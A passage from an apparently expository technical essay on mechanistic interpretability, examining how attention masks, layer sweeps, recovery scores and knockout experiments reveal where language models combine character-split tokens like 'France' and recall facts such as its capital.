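The second is mostly true. Nine of the ten tokens are cities, with a total probability of 0.69, and national capitals account for 88% of that. The exceptions are Toronto and Frankfurt, with 0.085 between them. Frankfurt is not a state capital either. Toronto is a provincial capital that people often mistake for Canada's national one, so a model predicting capitals might include it.

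The third premise is plausible, since a model that had only detected a question about a place would be unlikely to favor Rome and Madrid over other large cities. There is independent evidence that a model can identify the type of answer needed without identifying the answer itself. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, gave BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, a worked example before each question. The examples helped it choose the right type of answer, such as a city, but did little to help it choose the right answer within that type.

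The fourth premise is the weakest, because two other explanations fit the same list.

One possibility is that "Paris" still leads because it is the model's default guess for any capital. In that case the mask may have removed the country completely, and the remaining 0.181 is not evidence that the model knows about France. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a model completes "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because the words "was born in" often precede it, whoever the person is. The paper also examines 1,209 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, which earlier researchers had used to study how models recall facts. In 510 of them the model probably relied on shortcuts such as the sound of a name. A correct top answer is therefore weak evidence that the model used the fact.

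The other explanation is that the masked model still had some information about France. Five of the six capitals that gained are European, and the three most likely, Rome, Berlin and Madrid, belong to countries that border France. Perhaps that information identified the region but not the country. Fame alone does not explain the order well. London is among the most written-about capitals, yet it has about a sixth of Rome's probability, and Tokyo, Beijing and Moscow do not appear. However, nobody has shown what this model predicts without information about the country, and those predictions may also favour continental Europe.

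Some of the surviving information may be spelling, since later positions can still attend to each letter. "Frankfurt" shares its first four letters with "France", and Helsinki is the capital of Finland, which also begins with "F". These matches could be coincidences. If they aren't, the model was using the letters without having combined them into a country. That would fit the hypothesis but contradict the claim that the model had no information about the name. A simple check would be to mask the name in a question about Spain, where "Frankfurt" and "Helsinki" should be less likely if the model is using spelling.

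Even if the masked answers are guesses, they may still depend on the name. Saynova and colleagues sorted prompts by how the model seemed to reach its answer, then stopped the final position from attending to the subject. In GPT-2 XL, this lowered the probability of the predicted answer by up to about 80% where the model had recalled an exact fact, and by about 40% where it had guessed.

### The same question without a country

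To separate these explanations, an experimenter needs to know what the model answers when the question names no country. Yang and colleagues do not report such a baseline. Without it, readers cannot tell how 0.181 compares with the value "Paris" would get from the words "What is the capital of" alone.

The closest precedent is an experiment on BERT by Cao and colleagues. They blanked out the subject as well as the answer, so that "Steve Jobs was born in [blank]" became "[blank] was born in [blank]" and the model could rely only on the wording. The resulting predictions had correlations above 0.6 with the predictions for real subjects in more than half of the relations they tested. Much of what looked like knowledge about the subjects came from the prompt. In the unmasked France run, the wording alone could hardly produce a near-certain "Paris", but in the masked run the model may be relying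 much more on the wording, as BERT did.

Each way of removing the country has drawbacks. "What is the capital of this country?" is natural English, but a chat model may reply with a question about which country is meant. The experimenter can then compare only the listed national capitals, dividing each one's probability by their total. In the masked run, "Paris" has 30% of that total. Alternatively, the experimenter can begin the answer with "The capital is" in every run, including the two original ones, so that a city is the natural next word.

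Replacing the six letters with six identical neutral characters, such as underscores, matches the masked run most closely because every other token keeps its position. However, a row of underscores may look like a quiz or a form and prompt a different kind of answer. The question must also stay split into single characters, or the comparison would measure the effect of a change in tokenization as well as that of the missing country.

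A model cannot have memorised the capital of an invented country. Saynova and colleagues used invented people for the same reason. However, invented names still carry hints. For example, a model may assign someone with a Korean-sounding name to South Korea, and Saynova and colleagues found signs of the same effect for names that do not belong to people. A made-up country ending in "-land" or "-stan" would push the model's guesses towards a region. Averaging over many invented names would reduce the problem, as would using several kinds of placeholder.

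Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing the subject of a prompt with a similar one, because the new prompt remains an ordinary sentence. Replacing France with Italy would show how far the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" moves when the prompt names a different country, whereas the baseline requires that the model receive no information about which country is meant. If the Italy question favoured "Rome" about as strongly as the France question favours "Paris", the masked value of 0.07 would lie near the midpoint, as we would expect if the mask removed France without putting Italy in its place.

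With a baseline in hand, the experimenter can estimate how much of the country's contribution the mask removed. If $L$ is the log-odds or log-probability of "Paris" in each run,

$$\text{share removed} = \frac{L_{\text{unmasked}} - L_{\text{masked}}}{L_{\text{unmasked}} - L_{\text{baseline}}}$$

The table applies this formula to four hypothetical baselines.

| Probability of "Paris" with no country named | Share removed, by log-odds | Share removed, by log-probability |
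|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 76% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 87% | 57% |
| 0.18 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 107% | 142% |

If the baseline were 0.01, the masked model would still favour "Paris" far more than a model given no country, so it must have kept some information about France. A baseline of 0.18 would suggest that its preference for "Paris" was only a guess. At 0.30, masking the name would be worse than omitting it, perhaps because the separate letters suggested other places or because the mask caused general damage, which needs its own controls. Measured by log-odds, the mask removed at least three quarters of the country's contribution in all four cases. Measured by log-probability, it removed anywhere from about a third to all of it, so the size of the effect remains uncertain until someone runs the baseline.

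The other tokens should also be compared with the baseline. If the baseline gave Rome, Berlin and Madrid as much probability as the masked run did, their closeness to France would be irrelevant. If "Frankfurt" appeared only in the masked run, spelling would be the more likely source. If the baseline list also included "Toronto", there would be no reason to suspect that the mask had damaged the model's understanding of "capital".

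The two lists show that the prediction of "Paris" depended heavily on the blocked links, which may include the self-links. We can't tell from any of this in which layers those links matter, because Yang and colleagues name neither the masked layers nor the model. A mask on all layers could produce this distribution, and so might one on the first few.

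## Finding the layers where the pieces are combined

To find the layers in which the letters need to interact, an experimenter repeats the test with the mask on different sets of layers and plots the outcome against the layer number. Three such sweeps are common. In a model whose $L$ layers count from 0, they mask these sets:

$$\text{start-layer: } \{\ell_0, \dots, L-1\} \qquad \text{end-layer: } \{0, \dots, k\} \qquad \text{window: } \{c-w, \dots, c+w\}$$

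The start-layer sweep applies the mask from a chosen layer $\ell_0$ to the last layer, the end-layer sweep applies it from the first layer to a chosen layer $k$, and the window sweep applies it to a few neighbouring layers centred on layer $c$.

### What each curve can show

A start-layer curve shows the layer from which the letters no longer need to attend to one another. If masking from layer 5 upward leaves the answer unchanged, then attention between the letters in layers 0 to 4 was enough. The difference between neighbouring points measures the effect of a single layer. For example, moving the start from 3 to 4 unmasks layer 3, while the layers below it stay unmasked and those above it stay masked.

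Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, used this sweep to find where a model identifies its task as translation. They put example translations in the prompt and blocked attention to them from a chosen layer onward. When the blocking started in an early layer, the model's translations were almost worthless. Quality rose steeply as the starting layer moved through the middle of the model, then levelled off well before the last layer, at around layer 14 of 32 when Llama 7B translated from French to English. To test whether this plateau only marked the point where the model no longer needed to attend to any of the input, they also blocked attention to the entire input, including the sentence to translate. The models needed that attention until much later layers.

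Each point on an end-layer curve comes from masking attention in every layer below a given layer and leaving it unmasked in every layer above. The curve shows the first layer that matters and whether later layers can make up for the loss of earlier ones.

Running both sweeps can locate an effect better than running either alone. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) trained single input vectors that each let a model reproduce a whole passage. Placing such a vector before the passage lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about how a text continues, from 61.9% to 40.8%. Blocking attention to the vector in only the first several layers restored the original accuracy. Blocking it from the last layer downward changed little until the mask reached the early layers. The harm therefore came from the early layers, although attention to the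 vector was strongest in the late layers.

Large attention weights are thus a poor guide to where a mask will matter. Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026), in *From Senses to Decisions*, found the same in a model that answers questions about videos. The final position's attention to the video jumped at layer 31, but blocking that attention from layer 31 through the last layer left accuracy unchanged at 42.24%.

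Blocking attention only within a window of layers measures what those few layers contribute to an otherwise normal run. Information can easily bypass a single blocked layer, which is why *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that control robots, also used wider windows. When Geva and colleagues blocked GPT-2's final position from attending to the words that express the relation, they found a significant change only with windows wider than one layer. Wider windows also produced larger falls, so the heights of curves from different widths cannot be compared.

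Wide windows can also mislead, because each point on the curve mixes the effects of several layers. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that copied intact internal states into a damaged run, ten neighbouring layers at a time. The curve had two peaks, at layers 0 to 8 and 18 to 25, but the second was an artefact of copying ten layers at once. Testing single layers was misleading too, because no MLP had an effect above about 0.03 alone, while MLPs 1 to 8 together had an effect of 0.78. It is therefore sensible to run at least two widths and trust only the features that appear at every width.

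### An invented example

Suppose a model with 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15, answers 90% of a set of questions correctly when the names are split into single characters. If the letters of each name can't attend to one another in any layer, it answers 30% correctly. Layers 2, 3 and 4 combine the letters, and each adds 20 percentage points when the letters can attend to one another in that layer. Layer 10 is a backup. If the early layers would leave accuracy below 60%, layer 10 combines the letters and raises accuracy to 60%. Otherwise it adds nothing.

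The table gives the accuracy for every sweep, with $x$ as the start, the end or the centre of the mask.

| Layer $x$ | Mask $x$ to 15 | Mask 0 to $x$ | Mask $x-1$ to $x+1$ | Mask $x$ only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 30% | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| 2 | 30% | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| 3 | 50% | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| 4 | 70% | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| 5 | 90% | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| 6 to 9 | 90% | 60% | 90% | 90% |
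| 10 to 15 | 90% | 30% | 90% | 90% |

The start-layer curve rises between layers 2 and 5, which locates the main route exactly, but it doesn't show the spare route. Masking from layer 4 or below also blocks layer 10, so the model can't use the spare route. When masking starts later, the main route is enough.

The end-layer curve shows the spare route as a long plateau at 60%, followed by a second drop at layer 10. But it doesn't show layer 4's role, because by then the model is already relying on layer 10. An experimenter with only this curve might conclude that the early combining ends at layer 3.

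The three-layer window produces a dip in accuracy that is five layers wide, although only three layers normally combine the tokens. Neither this window nor the single-layer mask shows any effect at layer 10. The experimenter can reveal the spare route directly by masking layers 2 to 4 and layer 10 together. Accuracy is 60% with only layers 2 to 4 masked, 90% with only layer 10 masked and 30% with both masked.

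Real models have such spare parts. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that when either of two parts is enough for a task, methods that damage parts of a model can miss them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures this problem in GPT-2 small, where earlier research had found eight backup attention heads. Ranking the heads by the harm from removing each one alone barely separated the backups from the rest, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by how much more each mattered after the three main heads were removed scored 0.94.

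### Counting the words a model rebuilds

Yang and colleagues combined the start-layer sweep with a direct measure of how many words a model had rebuilt. They tested Gemma-2-9B-It, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on four multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC-Easy, its harder companion ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenbookQA. They chose these benchmarks because *Broken Tokens?* had used them to study unusual tokenization. That paper found that instruction-tuned models kept up to 90.8% of their performance across 20 benchmarks when their input was split into single characters.

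The measure is the recovery score. At each layer $\ell$, Yang and colleagues compare the hidden state at every character position $j$ with the model's input vectors for all tokens in the vocabulary:

$$p_j^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\left(W_{\text{embed}}\, h_j^{(\ell)}\right)$$

They keep the five best matches at each position and pool them into one set, $\mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}$. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of distinct canonical tokens in the text, the recovery score is the share of them that appear in the pool:

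$$R^{(\ell)} = \frac{|\mathcal{T} \cap \mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}|}{|\mathcal{T}|}$$

The France question has seven canonical tokens and thirty characters. If a layer's pool contained every token except "capital" and "France", the score would be 5/7, or 71%. The measure is lenient, because thirty positions can supply up to 150 candidates for seven tokens. It also counts tokens that need no combining, such as the question mark.

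The following table gives the accuracy with canonical tokens, the change in accuracy when the input is split into characters, and the highest recovery score across layers.

| Model | Benchmark | Canonical accuracy (%) | Change with characters (points) | Highest recovery score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-It | ARC-Easy | 96.8 | −3.5 | 96.8 |
| | ARC-Challenge | 90.6 | −4.0 | 96.6 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 80.7 | −5.9 | 96.4 |
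| | OpenbookQA | 87.8 | −7.8 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ARC-Easy | 95.6 | −2.3 | 53.8 |
| | ARC-Challenge | 91.6 | −4.0 | 55.4 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 85.3 | −9.1 | 51.1 |
| | OpenbookQA | 86.6 | −8.2 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | ARC-Easy | 88.6 | −35.8 | 69.9 |
| | ARC-Challenge | 76.6 | −33.8 | 71.2 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 73.9 | −33.4 | 55.9 |
| | OpenbookQA | 77.0 | −30.8 | 58.6 |

Gemma fits the hypothesis well, since it recovers nearly all words and loses little accuracy. The other two models fit it less well, because Llama has a higher recovery score than Qwen on every benchmark but loses roughly 4 to 16 times as many accuracy points. A model's highest recovery score therefore cannot explain on its own why some models handle characters better than others.

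Timing may explain part of this. Gemma recovers most words in its early layers, while Llama recovers only some of them early and most of the rest in its middle and late layers, which may be too late to use them fully. Qwen may also represent words in a form that doesn't resemble their input vectors, which this score would miss.

For the same reason, the layer where a word becomes readable may not be the layer where its pieces are combined. When Kaplan and colleagues cut whole words into two to five pieces, the share they could read from the hidden states began to rise after layer 4 and peaked around layers 16 and 17. The model may have identified many of those words earlier and only made them readable later. Decoding alone cannot show whether it did, but masking shows at which layers the pieces still need to interact.

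### What happens when the letters cannot interact

In Yang and colleagues' start-layer sweeps, accuracy fell substantially in all three models when the in-group mask started in the early layers, and much less when it started later. *Label Words are Anchors* (2023) found a similar dependence in prompts that contain labelled examples, where blocking the labels from gathering information in the shallow layers, those nearest the input, significantly impaired the models. Yang and colleagues' result also fits Busigin and Pinter's patching experiments, in which models with rotary position encoding, a common way of representing word order, combined the pieces over one to five layers.

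Masking only the first five layers lowered recovery scores in all three models and on all four benchmarks, even though the letters could attend to one another freely from the sixth layer on. Later layers therefore did not fully compensate for the mask. This mask is one point on an end-layer sweep, but Yang and colleagues used it to measure recovery, not accuracy, so the result doesn't show how many questions the models could still have answered by combining the letters late.

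The accuracy for each starting layer, the fall in recovery after masking the first five layers, and the recovery scores for individual layers are reported only as plotted curves. Only the highest recovery score for each model and benchmark is printed as a number. The curves show the direction and rough size of the effects, but not exactly how many points a layer contributes or the precise layer where a curve levels off.

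### Removing a recovered word

A readable word might be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, Yang and colleagues left attention alone and tried to delete the recovered words from the hidden states. For a canonical token $t$, they took its vector $w_t$ from the output embedding, the matrix that turns the last hidden state into scores for the next token. At each of the word's character positions, they then replaced the hidden state $h$ with a new one, $h'$:

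$$h' = h - (w_t \cdot h)\, w_t$$

The aim is to remove the part of the hidden state that points in the direction of the word and to keep everything else. As printed, the formula does this only if $w_t$ has length one. In general, the match between the new hidden state and the word is

$$w_t \cdot h' = \left(1 - \lVert w_t \rVert^2\right) (w_t \cdot h)$$

If the vector has length 0.5, three quarters of the match remains, but if it has length 2, the match changes sign and triples in size. The intervention repeats in every layer from the starting layer to the last. Ignoring what the layers add in between, ten repetitions would reduce the match to about 6% of its original size in the first case and multiply it by 59,049 in the second. Dividing the subtracted term by $\lVert w_t \rVert^2$ avoids the problem. The code may do this, or scale the vectors to length one beforehand. If it does neither,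 some of the lost accuracy could come from hidden states that the intervention has inflated.

The recovery score uses the input embedding, whereas the removal uses the output embedding. Some models have a single matrix for both, but in a model with two separate matrices, the experimenter deletes a different direction from the one used to find the word.

The results resemble those of the attention mask. Accuracy fell substantially when the removal started in the layers where words first become readable. It recovered quickly as the removal started at later layers, then levelled off. These curves also have no printed values.

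Llama's recovery has two stages. Only about a quarter of the canonical tokens become readable in the early layers, and the share then rises sharply to most of them in the middle and late layers. Starting the removal early greatly reduced accuracy, while starting it after the second stage had little effect. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model relies disproportionately on the words it recovers early, and that the later ones are largely redundant.

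That conclusion goes slightly beyond what the sweep shows. A removal that starts early continues to the last layer, so it can also delete words that would have become readable in the second stage, when the model might have used them. Removing directions only in the early layers would separate the two effects. The early quarter may also include single-character tokens, such as punctuation. If the prompts label the answer options with letters, deleting the direction of "A" from the position of "A" could damage the label and lower accuracy without removing any rebuilt word.

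### Checks on the recovery score

The pooled score can count a word as recovered because it appears among the best matches at an unrelated position. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, counting a word only if it was readable at the positions of its own characters. Scores fell slightly, but the curves kept their shapes. Changing the number of matches kept per position from five to other values between 1 and 20 raised or lowered the curves but didn't change where they began to rise.

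Recovery also occurred when Yang and colleagues split the text at random into pieces of varying length, so it is not limited to text split into single characters.

Yang and colleagues also analysed recovery for canonical tokens of different lengths. This is a useful check because the overall score gives a short word such as "is" the same weight as "capital", which requires the model to combine more letters.

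To examine the effect of model size, Yang and colleagues added Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1. Within a family, models that recovered more words in their early layers also handled characters better. Yang and colleagues could not trace the differences between families to any single design feature. The correlation supports the idea that early recovery is useful, but larger models in a family are usually better at many things.

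### What a start-layer sweep cannot settle

A mask that starts at layer 0 covers every layer, so a low score there shows that the letters need to interact somewhere, but not that they need to do so in layer 0 or even in the first half of the model. If a model combined the letters only in layer 20, starting the mask at layer 0 would still be as harmful as any other start. An earlier start blocks every link that a later one does, plus more, so if blocking links never helps, accuracy can't fall as the start moves to later layers. The useful evidence is therefore how soon accuracy recovers.

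The sweep can also exaggerate how much the model depends on its early layers. In the invented example, starting the mask at layer 2 instead of layer 5 lowers accuracy by 60 points, but masking only layers 2 to 4 lowers it by 30, and the difference comes from the spare route. Yang and colleagues' accuracy curves could exaggerate this dependence in a similar way, and an end-layer sweep on the same benchmarks would show whether they do.

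If accuracy collapses without in-group attention, that attention is necessary, but it may not be sufficient. The model may need the MLPs and the surrounding words just as much to turn six letters into a country. The plateau shows only that in-group attention in the layers before it is enough when everything else in the model works normally. An experimenter can narrow the claim by leaving the links open in a few layers and closing them everywhere else. In the invented example, opening only layers 2 to 4 would keep accuracy at 90%, while opening only layer 10 would give 60%.

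## Following information that gets around the mask

An in-group mask stops the letters of "France" from attending to one another, but every later position can still attend to all six. One of those positions might combine them into a representation of the country. If "Paris" keeps some of its probability under the mask, this is one possible reason. The experimenter can test for it by also masking attention from the later positions to the letters.

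### Where the letters can still meet

A mask on every layer stops information from moving between the letters of the name. Attention carries information only forward through the text, so any indirect route from the "F" to the "e" would have to pass through a position between them, and all of those positions belong to the name. The hidden state at the "e" can therefore depend only on that letter and the words before the name. If the model still uses the full spelling, it must have combined the letters at a later position. A mask on only some layers doesn't guarantee this, because information can still move between the letters in the other layers.

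Collecting the letters from a later position is somewhat difficult because the model has to preserve their order. In models with rotary position encoding, a letter's position affects the attention weights but not the values directly, so a head that weighted all six letters equally would return much the same average for any rearrangement of them. The architecture still allows several heads to preserve the order by each favouring a different distance, and the MLP at the later position could then combine their outputs.

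The early masks of Yang and colleagues left this bypass open, and the models still lost accuracy, which suggests that the bypass is at best a partial substitute. Without a mask, the models also seem to do most of the combining inside the span, since most recovered words were readable at their own characters. But neither result shows what happened in the France question, where "Paris" kept a probability of 0.181.

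### Closing the other routes

The follow-up masks need some text between the name and the final position, so the experimenter could add a chat template or the word "Answer:" at the end of the question. The table lists the possible outcomes when each mask covers all layers.

| Blocked links | How the name can still reach the answer | If "Paris" stays likely | If "Paris" becomes unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
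| Within the name | Later positions attend to six separate letters | Later positions can combine the letters, or the model doesn't need the whole name | The model relies on combining the letters inside the name |
| From later text to the name | The final position attends to the name directly | The model can do without later text as a carrier | Later text carries the name or helps the final position attend to it |
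| From the final position to the name | Later text collects the name and passes it on | Later text carries enough to identify the country | The final position needs direct access |
| Within the name, and from later text to it | The final position attends to six separate letters | The final position can combine the letters alone | If the fall is larger than with the first mask, later text was helping |
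| Within the name, and from the final position to it | Later text attends to six separate letters | Later text can combine the letters and pass on the result | If the fall is larger than with the first mask, direct access was helping |
| From both later text and the final position to the name | No route | "Paris" is a guess from the rest of the question | The answer depended on the name |

The combined masks matter because either route may be enough alone. Blocking only later text or only the final position could then change nothing, and the name might seem irrelevant. If blocking both did change the output, it would show that the model had used whichever route remained.

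The last mask in the table is also a strict check on the code. When no later position can attend to the name in any layer, the prediction cannot depend on which letters are there. Replacing "France" with "Norway", which also has six letters, must give the same next-token distribution apart from rounding. If it doesn't, information about the name is still reaching later positions. Adding the in-group mask must also leave the distribution unchanged, because no later position can use information passed between the letters.

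This mask gives another baseline with no country while keeping every token in place. If "Paris" is clearly less likely with this mask than with the in-group mask, later positions were probably using the separate letters. However, the mask leaves a gap of six positions that no later position can attend to, which is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the experimenter should compare this baseline with one that uses ordinary wording.

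A different design closes the bypass without hiding the whole name. The experimenter blocks all positions after the name from attending to "F", "r", "a", "n" and "c", but lets them attend to the "e", so information about the first five letters can reach the answer only through the "e". The experimenter then runs the question with the in-group links open and again with them closed. If "Paris" is nearly certain in the first run and its probability falls sharply in the second, the "e" must hold enough of the combined name to identify France. If "Paris" is already unlikely in the first run, the "e" alone is not enough, and the model normally draws on several of the letters' positions.

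### The knockout study of 2023

Geva and colleagues established this way of tracing information using GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are now several generations old. They used short factual prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the subject is "Beats Music" and the answer is "Apple". They kept only the prompts that each model completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J. The study used the tokenizer's ordinary tokens for names rather than single letters.

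Blocking the final position from attending to the subject in a window of middle or upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the words outside the subject lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The final position therefore seems to receive information about the relation, such as "is owned by", before information about the subject.

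Part of the 60% arises because some prompts begin with the subject, and both models depend heavily on the first position whatever token it holds. When Geva and colleagues left that position open, blocking the rest of the subject lowered the probability by up to 40%. This is another reason to leave the links to the start token open.

They also tested which subject tokens matter by blocking the final position from all but one of them. In GPT-2, the probability usually stayed intact when the last subject token was left open, but typically fell by 50% to 100% when the open token was the first or the second to last. This supports the idea that the information the model uses is combined at the last token of a name. But words after the subject could still attend to all of it, so the test with only the "e" open should block every later position, not just the final one.

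Geva and colleagues acknowledge that when they block attention between positions in a window of layers, information may already have passed between those positions in earlier layers. They argue that a link is still critical if removing it damages the prediction. But a small effect is harder to interpret, because information can also take an indirect route. In "Beats Music is owned by", the word "owned" can collect information about the company in early layers and pass it to the final position later. A small drop in the prediction's probability would therefore be weak evidence that the model doesn't use the subject.

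### Separating aggregation from enrichment

Blocking the final position from attending to the subject shows that the model needs information from the subject positions, but not how that information got there. Geva and colleagues therefore estimated how many facts about the subject the hidden state at its last token contained. They decoded the 50 vocabulary tokens that best matched this state and calculated the share that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words and short fragments. They call this share the attributes rate.

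The rate of related terms rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The average of a subject's input token vectors gave a rate of only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of the related terms must have come from the layers.

Geva and colleagues tested which parts of the layers supplied the subject's attributes by cancelling updates at the last subject token, ten layers at a time. In GPT-2, cancelling the early MLP updates lowered the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88% on average, while cancelling attention updates lowered it by less than 30%. This is their main evidence that enrichment depends mostly on the MLPs, whereas aggregation needs attention.

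Aggregation may still be important despite the smaller figure. When attention is cancelled in ten layers, the last token can still collect the earlier pieces in the other layers. The last piece may also be informative by itself, as a surname often is. And words on the right topic raise the attributes rate even if the model hasn't identified exactly the right thing. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, GPT-2's top tokens included "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". A hidden state that identified only the region could contain many related words without reliably giving the right capital.

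Enrichment matters for the answer. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention update at the final position had the answer as its best-matching token. When Geva and colleagues replaced the subject's hidden states with those from early layers, before enrichment had finished, this share fell by up to half. Just before attention extracted the answer, it ranked on average only about 1,000th among the tokens decoded from the subject's hidden state. The "e" of "France" might therefore hold everything the model needs even if "Paris" is far down its decoded list.

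An experimenter can use the same approach to tell which step failed in the France question. A start-layer sweep first finds the layer after which the model no longer needs attention between the letters. Cancelling MLP updates at the "e" only after that layer leaves the combining of the letters intact. If "Paris" then became less likely, that would suggest that the model needed those MLPs to add facts about France. The evidence would be stronger if the word "France" could still be decoded from the "e". Cancelling earlier MLPs would be harder to interpret, because both steps may use them.

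### What newer models change

The late transfer from the subject to the final position has replicated well. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 672 prompts that all the models they compared could complete. These included Mamba models, which carry information forward in a running state instead of using ordinary attention. Their calculations can nevertheless be rewritten in a form similar to attention. Blocking the subject from the final position reduced the probability of the answer in the later middle layers of every model. Llama 3 and Mistral also showed the same pattern as GPT-2.

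GPT-2 depended on the relation words mainly in early layers, while the Mamba models depended on them in later layers and did not share GPT-2's strong dependence on the first position. In Mamba-1, blocking the final position's access to itself in the last nine layers even raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, which Endy and colleagues could not explain. Blocking a link can therefore change a prediction for reasons that have little to do with losing the information the link carried.

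The account of enrichment has held up less well. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) examined 17 models from four families. They added noise to the subject's input vectors to disrupt the answer, then restored the output of one attention or MLP layer at the last subject token and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, the early MLPs had the largest effects. In Qwen models and DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention also had large effects.

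They then tested how much the restored answer depended on attention and on the MLP. In the layers where the effects were most concentrated, they kept the restored hidden state but replaced the output of one or the other with its noisy version. The table shows how much of the recovered probability was lost.

| Model | Loss after severing attention | Loss after severing the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
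| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

Severing attention had little effect in the two Qwen-based models, even though restoring it had helped a lot. Choe and colleagues attribute this to information travelling through other attention layers when one is blocked. When they cancelled attention outputs at the last subject token for five consecutive layers, the share of related tokens fell substantially in these models. For Qwen, a weak result from masking a single layer would therefore be little evidence of whether the letters need to interact.

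A model's family does not fully predict its results. LLaMA-3.2-3B also depended on early attention, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built on Qwen gave inconsistent results. Choe and colleagues compared MLP size, the number and type of attention heads, and vocabulary size, but none of these explained the differences.

Choe and colleagues found the same pattern as in the Qwen result with 100 sentences whose subjects were single tokens. These subjects have no pieces to combine, so the Qwen result may not reflect aggregation, even though early attention at the last subject token is where a model would be expected to combine the pieces of a name. One possible reason for the pattern is that a token also attends to itself, so restoring the attention output would put back information about the subject even if none came from another piece. The in-group mask is more specific than either of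 their interventions if it still lets each token attend to itself.

With single-token subjects, the word immediately after the subject also became more important in all the models. Choe and colleagues suggest that this word compensates when the subject has too few positions to build up information. In the France question, the next token is the question mark, which may matter more when "France" is one token than when it is six letters. The experimenter should therefore run the masks on later text with the name whole as well as split.

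### Text that guides without carrying the name

Masking later text cannot by itself show whether that text carried the name or did something else. The clearest evidence on this comes from He and colleagues' name-copying experiments on Qwen3-8B-Base, published in September 2026. They placed 100 names, half of them one token long and half two, in five prompt templates, such as one that introduces the person as a friend and then asks for the friend's name.

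When they blocked the surrounding text from attending to the name, the final position could still attend to it directly. Yet almost half of the answers identified the right person in different words, such as "George" for "Orwell" or "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien". The model still represented the person but had trouble reproducing the exact wording.

In two of the five templates, many of the failures were worse. For example, when asked which item in a list was a person's name, the model answered "Mouse" instead of "Nobel". Only in these two templates, the mask had also weakened the final position's attention to the name. When He and colleagues restored this attention to its original strength in every head, almost all the answers again identified the right person. The surrounding text had mattered mainly because it helped the final position attend to the name.

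They also ran the opposite test, in which the surrounding text could attend to the name but the final position could not. Almost all answers were wrong or contained no name, so the surrounding text had generally not stored the name. However, adding a fitting description after the name, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein", produced substantially more correct answers, although most were still wrong. A description of someone else did not help, and "a human" helped very little.

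If a mask on later text lowers the probability of "Paris" in the France question, the experimenter should therefore check whether the final position's attention to the name has also fallen and, if so, restore it. If the probability recovers, later text was guiding attention to the name. If it doesn't, later text may have been carrying information that the final position could not get elsewhere.

Copying a name differs from recalling a fact, however, because "Einstein" is already in the prompt, whereas "Paris" has to come from the model's weights. He and colleagues also draw this contrast. Since a model could copy a name without any enrichment, their results are little evidence of which layers combine six letters or add facts about a country. They do show how blocking one group of links can weaken attention along another, and there is no obvious reason why this should happen only in copying.

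The timing also agrees with the earlier work on facts. When He and colleagues let the model access a one-token name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 of its 36 layers, it never identified the person if the window lay in the first half, but often did if the window lay in the second. If the model handles "France" similarly, the letters can combine over many layers before the final position uses the result. But all of this evidence comes from one model and from names that the tokenizer left nearly whole.

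The finding about wording is encouraging for recall, because answering "Paris" requires only the concept. A testable prediction is that blocking only the later text from attending to the name should leave "Paris" likely, as long as the final position still attends to the name.

### Wrong answers can depend on the name too

An answer may be false even if every mask confirms that it depends on the name. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The model has learned a strong association between Obama and Chicago, and wrongly uses it to give his birthplace.

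They asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 to complete 12,293 factual prompts, then blocked attention to the subject and measured how far the next-token distribution moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on the KL divergence. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if blocking moved the distribution more than it did for the average correct answer, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about one wrong answer in six depended strongly on the subject.

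In the middle layers, the subject contributed about as much to the final position for associated hallucinations as for correct answers. Cheang and colleagues point out that this result is partly circular, because they had used attention masking to sort the answers. But other measurements support it. Corrupting the subject's hidden states directly had similar effects on both kinds of answer, and those hidden states had nearly the same average length. For unassociated hallucinations, the hidden states were up to about 5% shorter.

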